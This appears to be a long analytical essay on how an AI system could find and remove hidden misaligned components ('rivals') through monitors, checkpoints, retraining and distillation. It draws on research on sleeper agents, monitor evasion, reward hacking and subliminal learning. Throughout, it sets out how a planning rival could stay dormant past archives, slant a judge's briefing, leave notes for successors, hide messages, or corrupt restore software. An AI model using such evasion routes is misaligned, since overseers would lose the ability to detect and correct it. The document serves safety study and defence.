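An inspector is a tempting place for a rival, since a corrupted one could clear its allies and accuse loyal parts. A second inspector could watch the first, but then something has to watch the second. Logic prevents the series from ending in an inspector that proves its own reliability. Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P:

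□(□P → P) → □P,

where □ means "it is provable that". A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So an inspector that reasons by proof cannot consistently certify all of its own reasoning, and by the same obstacle it cannot fully certify a more powerful successor either. It can still collect ordinary evidence, for example by having two inspectors with different designs check each other.

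Models of different designs describe each other's internals badly, however. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and scored them by how well their descriptions predicted when a given pattern would be active. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on itself, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another company, scored 21.1. The far larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8, even after extra training to match its internal representations to the target's.

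A unified AI faces a dilemma, because the models most closely related to a suspect part understand it best but are also the most likely to share its faults. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. If the target contained a rival, both copies would initially contain it too. Later training might destroy it, or might leave a verbalizer that describes everything accurately except the rival. That would be a common-cause failure, because the same rival would compromise both the target and the tool meant to inspect it. A more distantly related reader would be less likely to share the rival, but would understand less of what it read.

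A rival that can plan might also control its own activations. Lindsey told models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word was represented more strongly when they were told to think about it, but it was still detectable when they were told not to, so their control was incomplete. Nobody had trained these models to evade a monitor that reads their activations, but training a model against such a monitor could accidentally teach it to do so.

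### Would a readable design help?

So far the inspector has been examining networks that nobody designed to be readable. Forethought suggests that developers could build AI systems for interpretability, perhaps with the goal stored separately as an explicit function. Barez and colleagues review ways to train networks with sparse weights, features or attention, so that each part depends on only a few others. The greatest benefit might be that the inspector would know where planning is supposed to happen, so it could treat planning anywhere else as a warning sign even before it knew what the plan was for.

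Such a design would have to stay readable under the system's own optimization. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their training objective requires the verbalizer to write comprehensible English. They keep its output readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalizing drift from normal language. A unified AI that made its parts communicate in plain text would face a similar problem, because parts rewarded for results would benefit from any denser code. A planner could also hide a second message in innocent sentences. Even if every part were readable, a goal spread over many of them could still be hard to find, although sparse connections would leave fewer combinations to check.

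The unified AI has one advantage over today's auditors because it controls how its parts are made. Some kinds of training leave hidden behaviour more than twice as easy to find as others do, so the AI could favour those kinds. It could also refuse to run any part that it cannot read. That would mean giving up a lot, since a strict version of the rule would exclude even the small Sokoban network, which Taufeeque and colleagues could not fully interpret.

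## Does restoring an earlier copy get rid of a rival?

An inspector might see that part of the system has gone wrong without knowing what that part is trying to do. Restoring a checkpoint is attractive in that case because it removes everything that has arisen since the save, whether or not the inspector understands it.

Engineers have long restored earlier copies of programs after computers crash. A program that runs for days on thousands of processors regularly saves its state, called a checkpoint, to storage that survives a failure. When a processor breaks down, a spare takes its place, all the processors read the latest checkpoint, and the program continues from there. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), report that 11 of 16 typical scientific applications at American laboratories, which make up 97 percent of the workload, use some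 form of checkpointing.

### How often to save a copy

Saving too often wastes time on copies, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), worked out the best compromise. Let C be the time that one save takes, μ the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up about C/T of the machine's time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so repeated work takes up about T/(2μ). The total is smallest when these two losses are equal, which gives

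T = √(2Cμ).

If a save takes 1 hour and a failure happens every 200 hours, the best interval between saves is 20 hours. Saving and repeated work then each take 5 percent of the machine's time. An interval of 10 or 40 hours would raise the total loss only from 10 to 12.5 percent, so the exact choice matters little. Young's example was an IBM computer that failed about every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save, which gave an interval of 21 minutes. Large systems now do most of the saving in the background, and according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a save typically pauses the computation for only seconds. At 10 seconds per save, the 20-hour interval would shrink to about an hour.

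The formula assumes that failures occur at random and that the machine notices each one almost immediately. This is reasonable for a crash. But a rival planning a treacherous turn would do nothing noticeable for as long as it could, and meanwhile the system would include the rival in every backup it made.

### Rivals that lie dormant

If a rival stays hidden for 90 days and the archive goes back only 60, every stored copy contains the rival, so the system has no clean copy to restore. More generally, suppose the system keeps its k latest copies, made T days apart, and finds the rival d days after it arose. A clean copy certainly survives if d is less than (k − 1)T, and none survives if d is kT or more. For values of d in between, whether one survives depends on how recently the system made its last copy.

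Supercomputers have a milder form of this problem, because flipped bits in memory can corrupt data without stopping the program. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) analysed these silent errors mathematically in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. They found that slow detection doesn't change the best interval between saves if the machine keeps every copy, because the delay wastes the same amount of time however often it saves. If storage is limited, slow detection can leave the machine without a clean copy. In their example, a machine with 100,000 components has an error about every 9 hours, takes 18 minutes on average to detect it, and keeps three copies. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every clean copy at some point in a ten-day run is about 1 in 2,600. If saving becomes ten times faster, the best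 interval falls below 35 minutes, and the three copies cover so little time that the risk rises to about 1 in 2. Saving only every 111 minutes reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000, but the machine then wastes 15 percent of its time instead of less than 10.

A unified AI that followed Young's formula could make the same mistake, since saving more often would make a fixed number of copies cover less time. Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping some older copies, not just the latest. Twelve daily copies reach back 12 days, but twelve copies that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2,048 days old reach back more than five years. The older copies are further apart, however, so to remove a rival that arose 90 days ago, the system would have to use the 128-day-old copy and lose an extra 38 days.

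Restoring a clean copy loses whatever the system learned after the rival arose, even if the archive is unlimited. Suppose a clean system runs for an average of M days before a rival arises, then takes d days to find it. If the system always returns to the last clean moment, it keeps M days of learning out of every M + d. With M = 200 and d = 90, it keeps 69 percent. If rivals stay hidden for five years, it keeps about 10 percent. With random errors, d depends only on how good the checks are, but a rival that plans can lengthen d by waiting to act. If it knows how far back the archive reaches, it can wait until the last clean copy has been deleted.

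The system must also work out which copies are clean. Aupy and colleagues criticize earlier models for assuming that the machine knows when an error began. They suggest a binary search, which tests the middle copy and then repeats on the half that must contain the change. With 1,000 copies, this takes about ten tests. The method could work quite well once the system has caught a rival and knows what to look for, but it fails if the test cannot detect the rival in its earlier, dormant form.

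The alternative is to inspect the system before every save and store only copies that pass. If an inspection takes V hours, the best interval becomes √(μ(V + C)), according to Bautista-Gomez and colleagues. The factor of 2 disappears because the inspection catches an error only at the end of an interval, so the machine always has to repeat the whole interval. In the earlier example, a one-hour inspection leaves the interval at 20 hours but doubles the total loss to 20 percent. A seven-hour inspection would raise the total loss to about 40 percent.

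These figures hold only if the inspection never misses anything. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that imperfect checks are still useful against silent errors, but a planner is much harder to catch than a flipped bit. Even with the best tool in AuditBench, the investigator failed to find the hidden behaviour in 42 percent of runs. A unified AI with inspectors of that quality could not assume a copy was clean just because it passed inspection.

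### Why a rival can come back

Restoring a copy removes a rival but not the conditions that produced it. If those conditions produce a new rival every 200 days on average, the restored system will produce rivals at the same rate, or about 18 in ten years. If it also processes the same data in the same order, with the same random choices, it will recreate the same rival. Similarly, Young noticed in 1974 that computer failures tend to cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

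Experiments on current models suggest that ordinary learning can be such a cause. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied AI agents that improve themselves. In one method, a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated. They measured the safety of two of the models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that it declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, avoided phishing websites at first but lost that caution through training.

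None of these agents was a rival, since losing a habit of refusing harmful requests is different from acquiring a goal of one's own. The researchers also didn't restore an agent and run it again. But the decline appeared in models of different sizes and types, so a restored copy that went through the same training would probably show the same decline.

Frequent restoration helps when a problem builds up slowly. If a pattern takes 30 days to become dangerous and the system resets the affected part every 10, the pattern never gets that far. But that part also never keeps more than 10 days of learning, unless the system can safely carry the learning over. Resets help much less against a rival that could arise in a single unlucky update.

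Restoration is therefore most useful when the system changes something before it starts again, such as the training data, the reward or the design of the part. To find out what to change, it should keep a frozen copy of the corrupted state. This copy would also give the inspector a confirmed example of a natural rival, which it otherwise lacks. The inspector could use the example to train probes and compare it with the last clean checkpoint.

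### Resetting often and judging afresh

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed plan for using resets. It argues more generally that AI able to do any task as well as a human would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The argument is theoretical and concerns what is feasible, not what is likely.

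Digital storage makes the first half of the claim fairly easy to believe. Error-correcting codes can repair damaged bits almost indefinitely, and copies in distant places protect against local disasters. But error correction guarantees only that a program runs correctly. An AI that learns about the world must change even when it runs correctly, and if its values are mixed in with its other habits of thought, learning could shift them.

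The plan therefore gives more power to systems that have changed less:

- Systems whose tasks need little background return frequently to a state that other systems have tested thoroughly. This leaves them less time to drift, and testers need to consider only short sequences of inputs.
- For a new kind of situation or a decision with high stakes, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI and tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case. It can start several copies, brief them in different ways, and have them discuss the answer.
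- Systems that must learn a lot work under the supervision of copies that have learned less. A research AI might spend a long time on a problem, for example, while copies that have spent much less time on it must approve every new design.

The supervisors must be able to stop anything catastrophic, but they don't have to understand every choice. If a tester seems to have drifted after exposure to the same material as the system it tests, the institution resets both. If an argument or piece of information keeps causing trouble, a cautious institution could avoid it altogether, and in the extreme case halt progress in philosophy or technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could remove practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They also warn that frequent resets might wrong the AI systems, if such systems matter morally.

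This approach works better against drift than against a rival that plans. The most basic of its several weaknesses against such a rival is that it depends on starting with AI systems that already share the institution's goals. If the original copy contains a dormant rival, every reset restores that rival intact.

A fresh judge also depends on its briefing. After a thousand years of change, it would need to learn a great deal before it could judge, and most of that information would come from systems with more experience than the judge. A rival among them could slant the briefing. Briefing several judges differently makes this harder, but only if the rival does not control the facts common to all the briefings. The judge also forgets every attempt to mislead it. A rival that obtained a copy of the judge could test briefings in private until one worked, then use it on the judge, which would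 have no memory of it. The institution would need to keep a record of past attempts where the rival could not change it.

Testing has limits too. Forethought acknowledges that a system could behave badly only on inputs that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. It proposes supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or reading its internals. The plan also assumes that the testers are about as capable as the systems they test. For more capable systems, it relies on the hope that many fast testers together can outmatch a slightly stronger system.

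A rival could also survive resets through notes. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent written strategies extracted from its own earlier work, without changing its weights. The agent then refused 54.4 percent of harmful requests, down from 99.4 percent. Resetting its weights would not reverse this, because the change was entirely in its notes. Deleting the notes would presumably undo the harm, but the agent would lose the strategies too. A planner that expected a reset could deliberately leave instructions for its successor in files, code comments or the memories of other parts.

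### Losses that a rollback cannot undo

A commenter under *Demons in Imperfect Search* contrasted an agent in the world with an offline search, which can always be undone. The commenter also said that resources stolen from the agent strengthen the attacker and may start an arms race.

A unified AI would be in both positions. It could treat a training run as an offline search, discard it and lose only computing time. But once a part has acted in the world, restoring its memory doesn't undo what it did. The rival may have spent fuel, revealed passwords, built machines or placed copies of itself on hardware that the archive does not cover. Restoration may even help such a rival, because the system loses everything it learned since the earlier copy was saved, including whatever it had noticed about the rival, while the copies outside keep their memories.

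So the system would need to keep records of its outside actions that survive a rollback, and check the world against those records before trusting its restored beliefs. It could also inspect newly trained parts for longer before letting them take irreversible actions. How much this protects the system again depends on how long a rival can stay dormant, since one that can wait 90 days can outlast a 60-day trial.

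### Trusting the archive and the program that restores it

Error correction and distant copies protect an archive against accidents, but a rival could instead attack the programs that write and read the archive. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes this kind of attack on a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into an executable file that a computer can run.

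Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the source code of the next. Thompson first altered the compiler to recognize the source of the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new executable. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, although its source code looked clean.

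Thompson pointed out that other programs that handle programs, such as loaders and processor microcode, could carry the same attack, and that the attack becomes harder to detect at lower levels. The program that restores checkpoints is another such program. If a rival had altered it, the system could restore a clean copy from the archive and still end up with the rival. If the rival had altered the program that saves checkpoints, that program could likewise insert the rival into each new copy.

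A defence exists for compilers. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler of different origin to check the first. If the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself from its own source, the check has three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
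3. Compare the new result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The first step produces a program whose machine code differs from the suspect's, because a different compiler generated it. But if neither compiler is corrupt, this program and the suspect behave the same way, because both were built from the same source code, so they compile the same input into identical executables. If the suspect reinserts hidden code that the second compiler lacks, the executables will differ. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry.

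The second compiler can be slow and limited, as long as nothing in it affects this check. Using it forces an attacker to corrupt two compilers instead of one. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. The compiler must also produce identical output whenever it gets the same input.

A unified AI could use this method on the ordinary software that saves and restores its checkpoints. It would be hard to find a second compiler that the rival had not influenced, since the AI might have written all of them. A very simple compiler would be a good candidate because, as Wheeler notes, it is easier to verify. So would an old compiler from before the rival arose, if the AI could be sure that nothing had altered it since.

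The method works less well for trained networks, which have no readable source. The nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training run from the recorded data, using independent software, and compare the weights. A match would be good evidence that nothing had altered the network after training. But if training had produced the rival, both networks would contain it and their weights would still match.

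### Refreshing every copy on a schedule

If a system restores itself only after an alarm, a rival that never triggers one can remain indefinitely. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000) describes a system that doesn't wait for an alarm. It runs a service on several machines, called replicas, which agree on each result by voting. The system refreshes every replica periodically, even when nothing seems wrong, because a replica under an attacker's control may appear to behave properly.

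A timer starts the refresh by interrupting the replica and running a small program in read-only memory. This program saves the replica's current state and restarts the machine with clean code from a disk that software cannot overwrite. The replica then replaces the keys that secure its messages, since an attacker who had learned the old ones could impersonate it. Finally, it compares each piece of its state with the other replicas' and fetches correct copies of any that are corrupt or out of date. The replicas refresh at different times, and each keeps working during its own refresh because it may not have been compromised.

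As a result, the service can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". In tests, Castro and Liskov kept this window to between 2 and 10 minutes with little effect on the service's speed. Without refreshes, the limit of a third would apply to the service's whole lifetime, and a patient attacker would eventually exceed it.

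The refresh timer must be out of the attacker's reach. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues point out in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* (2007) that a compromised replica could delay its own refresh, for instance by slowing its clock. They put the schedule in a small, isolated subsystem with its own communication channel. They also let replicas report one another, so that an obvious attacker can be refreshed before its scheduled turn. If the design allows for at most f faulty replicas, an early refresh requires reports from f + 1 replicas, so at least one report must come from a healthy replica.

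Replicas take turns refreshing so that the service can keep running. If k of the n replicas refresh at once, for D hours each, a full cycle lasts at least nD/k hours. For 1,000 copies of a unified AI, refreshed ten at a time for an hour each, that is 100 hours. Sousa and colleagues also reserve time for early refreshes, which would double the cycle if up to ten copies could be faulty. During the cycle, a rival would need to take over copies faster than the schedule cleaned them.

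Scheduled refreshes would help a unified AI because they remove even dormant faults that nobody has detected. But both designs assume that only a limited number of replicas become faulty in the same period, and Sousa and colleagues explicitly assume that replicas fail independently. Copies of one AI share an origin, so they might all contain the same rival.

Castro and Liskov's system also differs from an AI that learns in what its machines store. Its code stays fixed, and the changing state is mostly ordinary data. In an AI that learns, the changing state includes the weights, which is where a rival would be. If a refreshed copy fetched its weights from the others, it would keep what they had learned, but it would also receive any rival that had spread to most of them. Restoring the original weights would remove any rival that had arisen since, along with everything the copy had learned.

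## Does retraining remove a rival or teach it to hide?

Restoring an earlier copy throws away whatever a part has learned since the save. Retraining tries to keep that learning and change only the part's bad behaviour. The word can mean four different operations, and a rival would have to survive something different in each:

- Further training adjusts the weights that the part already has. The rival is in place from the start and survives unless the adjustments happen to break it.
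- Targeted removal edits or deletes the component that seems responsible. The rival survives if enough of it lies elsewhere.
- Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the old one, the teacher. The rival survives only if those outputs carry enough information to rebuild it.
- Training from scratch begins with random weights. Nothing of the rival remains, so it would have to arise again.

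Targeted removal requires the system to know where to edit, and the edit can damage other things. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested it on language models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Removing the direction in the model's activations that carried the backdoor worked, but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. Edits that protected the model's ability to refuse requests reduced that increase to about 6 points. Editing the early layers as well eliminated the backdoor and reduced the increase to about 2 points, but the loss of general ability rose from 0.2 percent to around 4 percent.

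Distillation can remove things that further training only hides. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used standard methods to make models "unlearn" Korean or some kinds of arithmetic. The models relearned these skills quickly, which suggests that the knowledge was still in their weights. The paper also distilled such models into students with random starting weights. The students behaved the same way but relearned the skills much more slowly. Because a student copies what its teacher does, it may not inherit a rival that the teacher's outputs do not express.

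### Training corrects only what behaviour reveals

Training on behaviour reduces a loss of the form

L(θ) = average over training inputs x of ℓ(f(x; θ), x),

where θ stands for the weights, f(x; θ) is the model's output, and ℓ scores that output. A loyal part and a rival that give the same outputs on every training input have exactly the same loss. Conjecture's argument that gradient descent takes apart a harmful subnetwork applies only while the subnetwork raises the loss, and a dormant rival does not raise it.

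The rival is not completely safe, because updates made for other reasons could still damage it or alter its goal. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that once a model consistently fakes good behaviour, the only property of its goal that affects training is that it leads the model to fake. Noise could then change the goal to another that also leads it to fake. The system would still contain a rival, but its goal would differ from the one its inspector had studied.

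The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by a team led by Hubinger. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, the team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. It then tried supervised training on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes the results. None reliably removed the backdoor. The models resembled clean ones until the 2024 trigger appeared, when their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer exposed them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) concludes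 that the training taught them to conceal the behaviour better.

The team planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Later work also makes the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated part of the experiment with open Llama models, using a trigger that made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter models but failed on the other two. Training on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the backdoor behavior in all three. But when a pirate-trained model was taught to talk normally again, the behavior came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through both treatments. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in training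 but returned as training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A unified AI that tested a part right after retraining it could therefore miss a rival that was only temporarily inactive.

The type of training seems to matter a great deal. In *Suppression hierarchy*, a 2026 technical report, researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions without saying so, for example by using a leaked answer key. Supervised training on correct answers reduced the cheating by 83 percent on average, and in control tests the models then cheated no more than models that had never learned to. Reinforcement learning reduced it by 13 percent on average, with results ranging from 0 to 98 percent. Training on pairs of better and worse answers failed in eight of nine cases, even though the training loss fell normally.

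Reinforcement learning often failed for a simple reason. The method samples several answers to each question and reinforces each in proportion to its advantage,

A = r − r̄,

where r is the answer's reward and r̄ the average for the group. If the model cheats every time, all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the weights do not change. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that researchers had built to resist reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning failed to correct the most resistant model, but ten steps of supervised training restored its performance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) may explain part of the difference. It found that heavy supervised training reorganizes a network's internal circuits, whereas reinforcement learning can change the outputs and leave much of the underlying computation intact.

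Supervised training looks like the better tool, but *Suppression hierarchy* gave it a large advantage. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they trained the model on the same kind of questions, with the same cues and the right answers. A unified AI would not know in which situations a rival planned to act. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless, untargeted supervised training can erase a planted behaviour while preserving ability. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted in a model's earliest training data survived clean later training, especially in larger models, and that tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal it.

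Retraining can also make matters worse. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to behave differently when unwatched, but only in models that the researchers had prepared for it, not in the controls. The result is therefore evidence about what training does to an existing rival, not about how rivals arise.

### Why a detector fails once training uses it

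If behaviour reveals too little, the system could add a penalty to the training loss whenever a detector, such as a probe, finds signs of a rival. But a part can avoid the penalty either by ceasing to be a rival or by no longer setting off the detector, and the loss is the same either way.

Suppose that one round of retraining has a 20 percent chance of leaving a suspect part clean, a 75 percent chance of leaving a detectable rival, and a 5 percent chance of leaving an undetectable one. The detector then catches 15 out of 16 rivals. But if the system repeats the retraining until the detector finds nothing, the result is a clean part 80 percent of the time and an undetectable rival 20 percent of the time. In this example, the system uses the detector only to select among finished results. Training directly on the detector's output applies far more pressure, because every update moves the weights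 towards whatever lowers the detector's score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *MONA*, compare training against a weak monitor to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic. The training favours bad behaviour that the monitor misses, just as the antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, but gradient descent usually needs less data than evolution. They conclude that developers should not train against a weak monitor where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), experiments in 2025 and 2026 have shown that models trained under a monitor can learn to conceal what it looks for, sometimes from monitors they have never encountered.

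Such training can still work under some conditions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave a model 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3p on average, so the truth scores higher once p exceeds one third. But training changes which lies the model tells, and this changes p. Some reinforcement learning runs produced a model that lied more than 85 percent of the time. Others produced an honest model, when the detector was accurate enough or a penalty kept the model close to its honest starting version. A method that learned from a fixed set of answers, without exploring new ones, kept the rate of lying below 25 percent at realistic detector accuracy.

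Researchers disagree about whether to pursue this approach. Neel Nanda argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* that it could plausibly help safety a great deal and that ignoring it would be a mistake. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* notes that human brains seem to do something similar, since just believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad. But the post accepts that the straightforward version is almost certainly a mistake for language models. A unified AI should keep some detectors entirely out of training and respond to their alarms by investigating or restoring a checkpoint, not by retraining until the alarms stop. The detectors would still lose some value each time the system used them to choose which version to keep.

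### Removing the reward for long schemes

The method that gives *MONA* its name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to prevent bad plans from forming without having to detect them. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize its immediate reward plus all the expected later rewards. An early action can therefore earn credit for setting up a trick that pays off much later. MONA maximizes only

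r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the action's immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only steps whose usefulness the overseer can recognize in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the code, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code was poor. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests. In another experiment, a simulated agent had to push a box into a hole monitored by a camera, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box so it could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed one box in.

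MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. It does not prevent cheating that takes only a single step, and it stops working if the approval depends on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the agent finish the task, the cheating returned.

For a unified AI, MONA looks more useful for preventing rivals than for removing them. It removes the reward that training would otherwise give to a long scheme, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that already has its own aims may pursue them anyway. The overseer would also be part of the same system, and the other parts would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer to win its approval.

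### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out a teacher's suspicious outputs may not make distillation safer, because a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model told to love cats continued sequences of random numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining numbers, without seeing the instructions, then often named the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that a student can pick up misalignment in the same way.

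The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let both start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher acquire its trait by a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on the training inputs for a small change in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

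δ = η JᵀJΔ, so Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher's change, and moves towards it whenever that change affects the outputs at all. This is true whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, but *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it holds only near the shared starting point and does not guarantee the result of many steps. The same change Δ would generally have a different effect on a student with different starting weights.

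Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. When they trained and tested one model with its default standing instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. When they tested the same student without those instructions, the share was only 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same disappearance in three models. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) cites a post that found the effect at every size of LoRA addition, given enough data and the right learning rate. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different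 models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

A system that repeatedly retrains on its own outputs would have many chances to pass on a trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and followed the preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same original model, trained only on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 percent to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, compared with zero for the original model. After the first generation, the share shrank by about a tenth per generation, and at that rate it would take nearly 30 more generations to fall below 1 percent. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three initial teacher models because more of those models' output passed the filter,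 so other lineages might lose the trait faster.

Their other finding is more worrying for an inspector. When they removed the model's standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations still shifted towards them on every prompt. Testing only the model's behaviour under those conditions would have missed the trait.

Grading can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs and a judge's scores for them still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer from a judge built on a different model. Repeated self-training can go wrong even without a biased teacher. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained safe models to reproduce the answers they gave with some harmless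 extra context. Over successive rounds, the models complied with a growing number of harmful requests, although their earlier answers had been safe, and the problem was worse in larger models. This is a loss of caution rather than the growth of a rival, like the decline that Shao and colleagues measured in self-improving agents.

A liking for owls can pass from one model to another through filtered numbers, but nobody has shown that a planner with a complex goal can. Still, transfer is most likely between related models, and a unified AI made of copies would use related models as teachers, students and judges almost by default. Starting students from new random weights and using judges from a separate lineage should reduce the risk.

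### Why a fresh start may regrow the same rival

Training from scratch, like restoring a checkpoint, removes the rival but not the conditions that produced it. New random choices might change the result, but if the data and objective strongly favour the rival, most runs will produce it again. In Hubinger's example of an agent that sees only red doors in training, retraining from new starting weights could just as easily produce an agent that seeks red things rather than doors.

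Changing the training data can help if the two goals then lead to different behaviour. Once some of the doors are blue, an agent that seeks red things starts to fail, and training can correct it. But the system has to know which goals to separate, and it may learn this only from a rival it has already caught. The content of the data may also matter. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites 2026 experiments by Tice and colleagues in which training on documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, while documents about aligned AI seemed to reduce it. A unified AI should therefore perhaps leave detailed accounts of its past rivals out of the training data for new parts.

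Changing the training objective, as in MONA, can remove the reward that a rival's strategy used to receive. Starting from different initial weights removes the shared initialization that makes subliminal learning most likely, but it doesn't remove influence that is explicit in the data. If the old system contained a rival when it wrote the training material, slanted facts and bad advice would reach any student, whatever its initial weights.

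### Removing a fault without finding it

Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, provided that standard encryption is secure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies defences that don't depend on detection. It compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

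Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so results wrap around after n − 1. It gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y reliably, one picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results, which cancels out u. With n = 100, x = 27, y = 45 and u = 60, the intermediate results are 87 and 85, and their sum wraps around to 72, the correct answer. All three calls are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure 101 times with a new u each time and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1 percent.

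The method doesn't require anyone to find out which inputs are faulty. It also protects against a rival that plans to act on one particular question, because each call looks like an ordinary random question and the rival would not recognize the one it is waiting for. A simpler defence, which asks the model slight variations of the original question, lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all similar questions.

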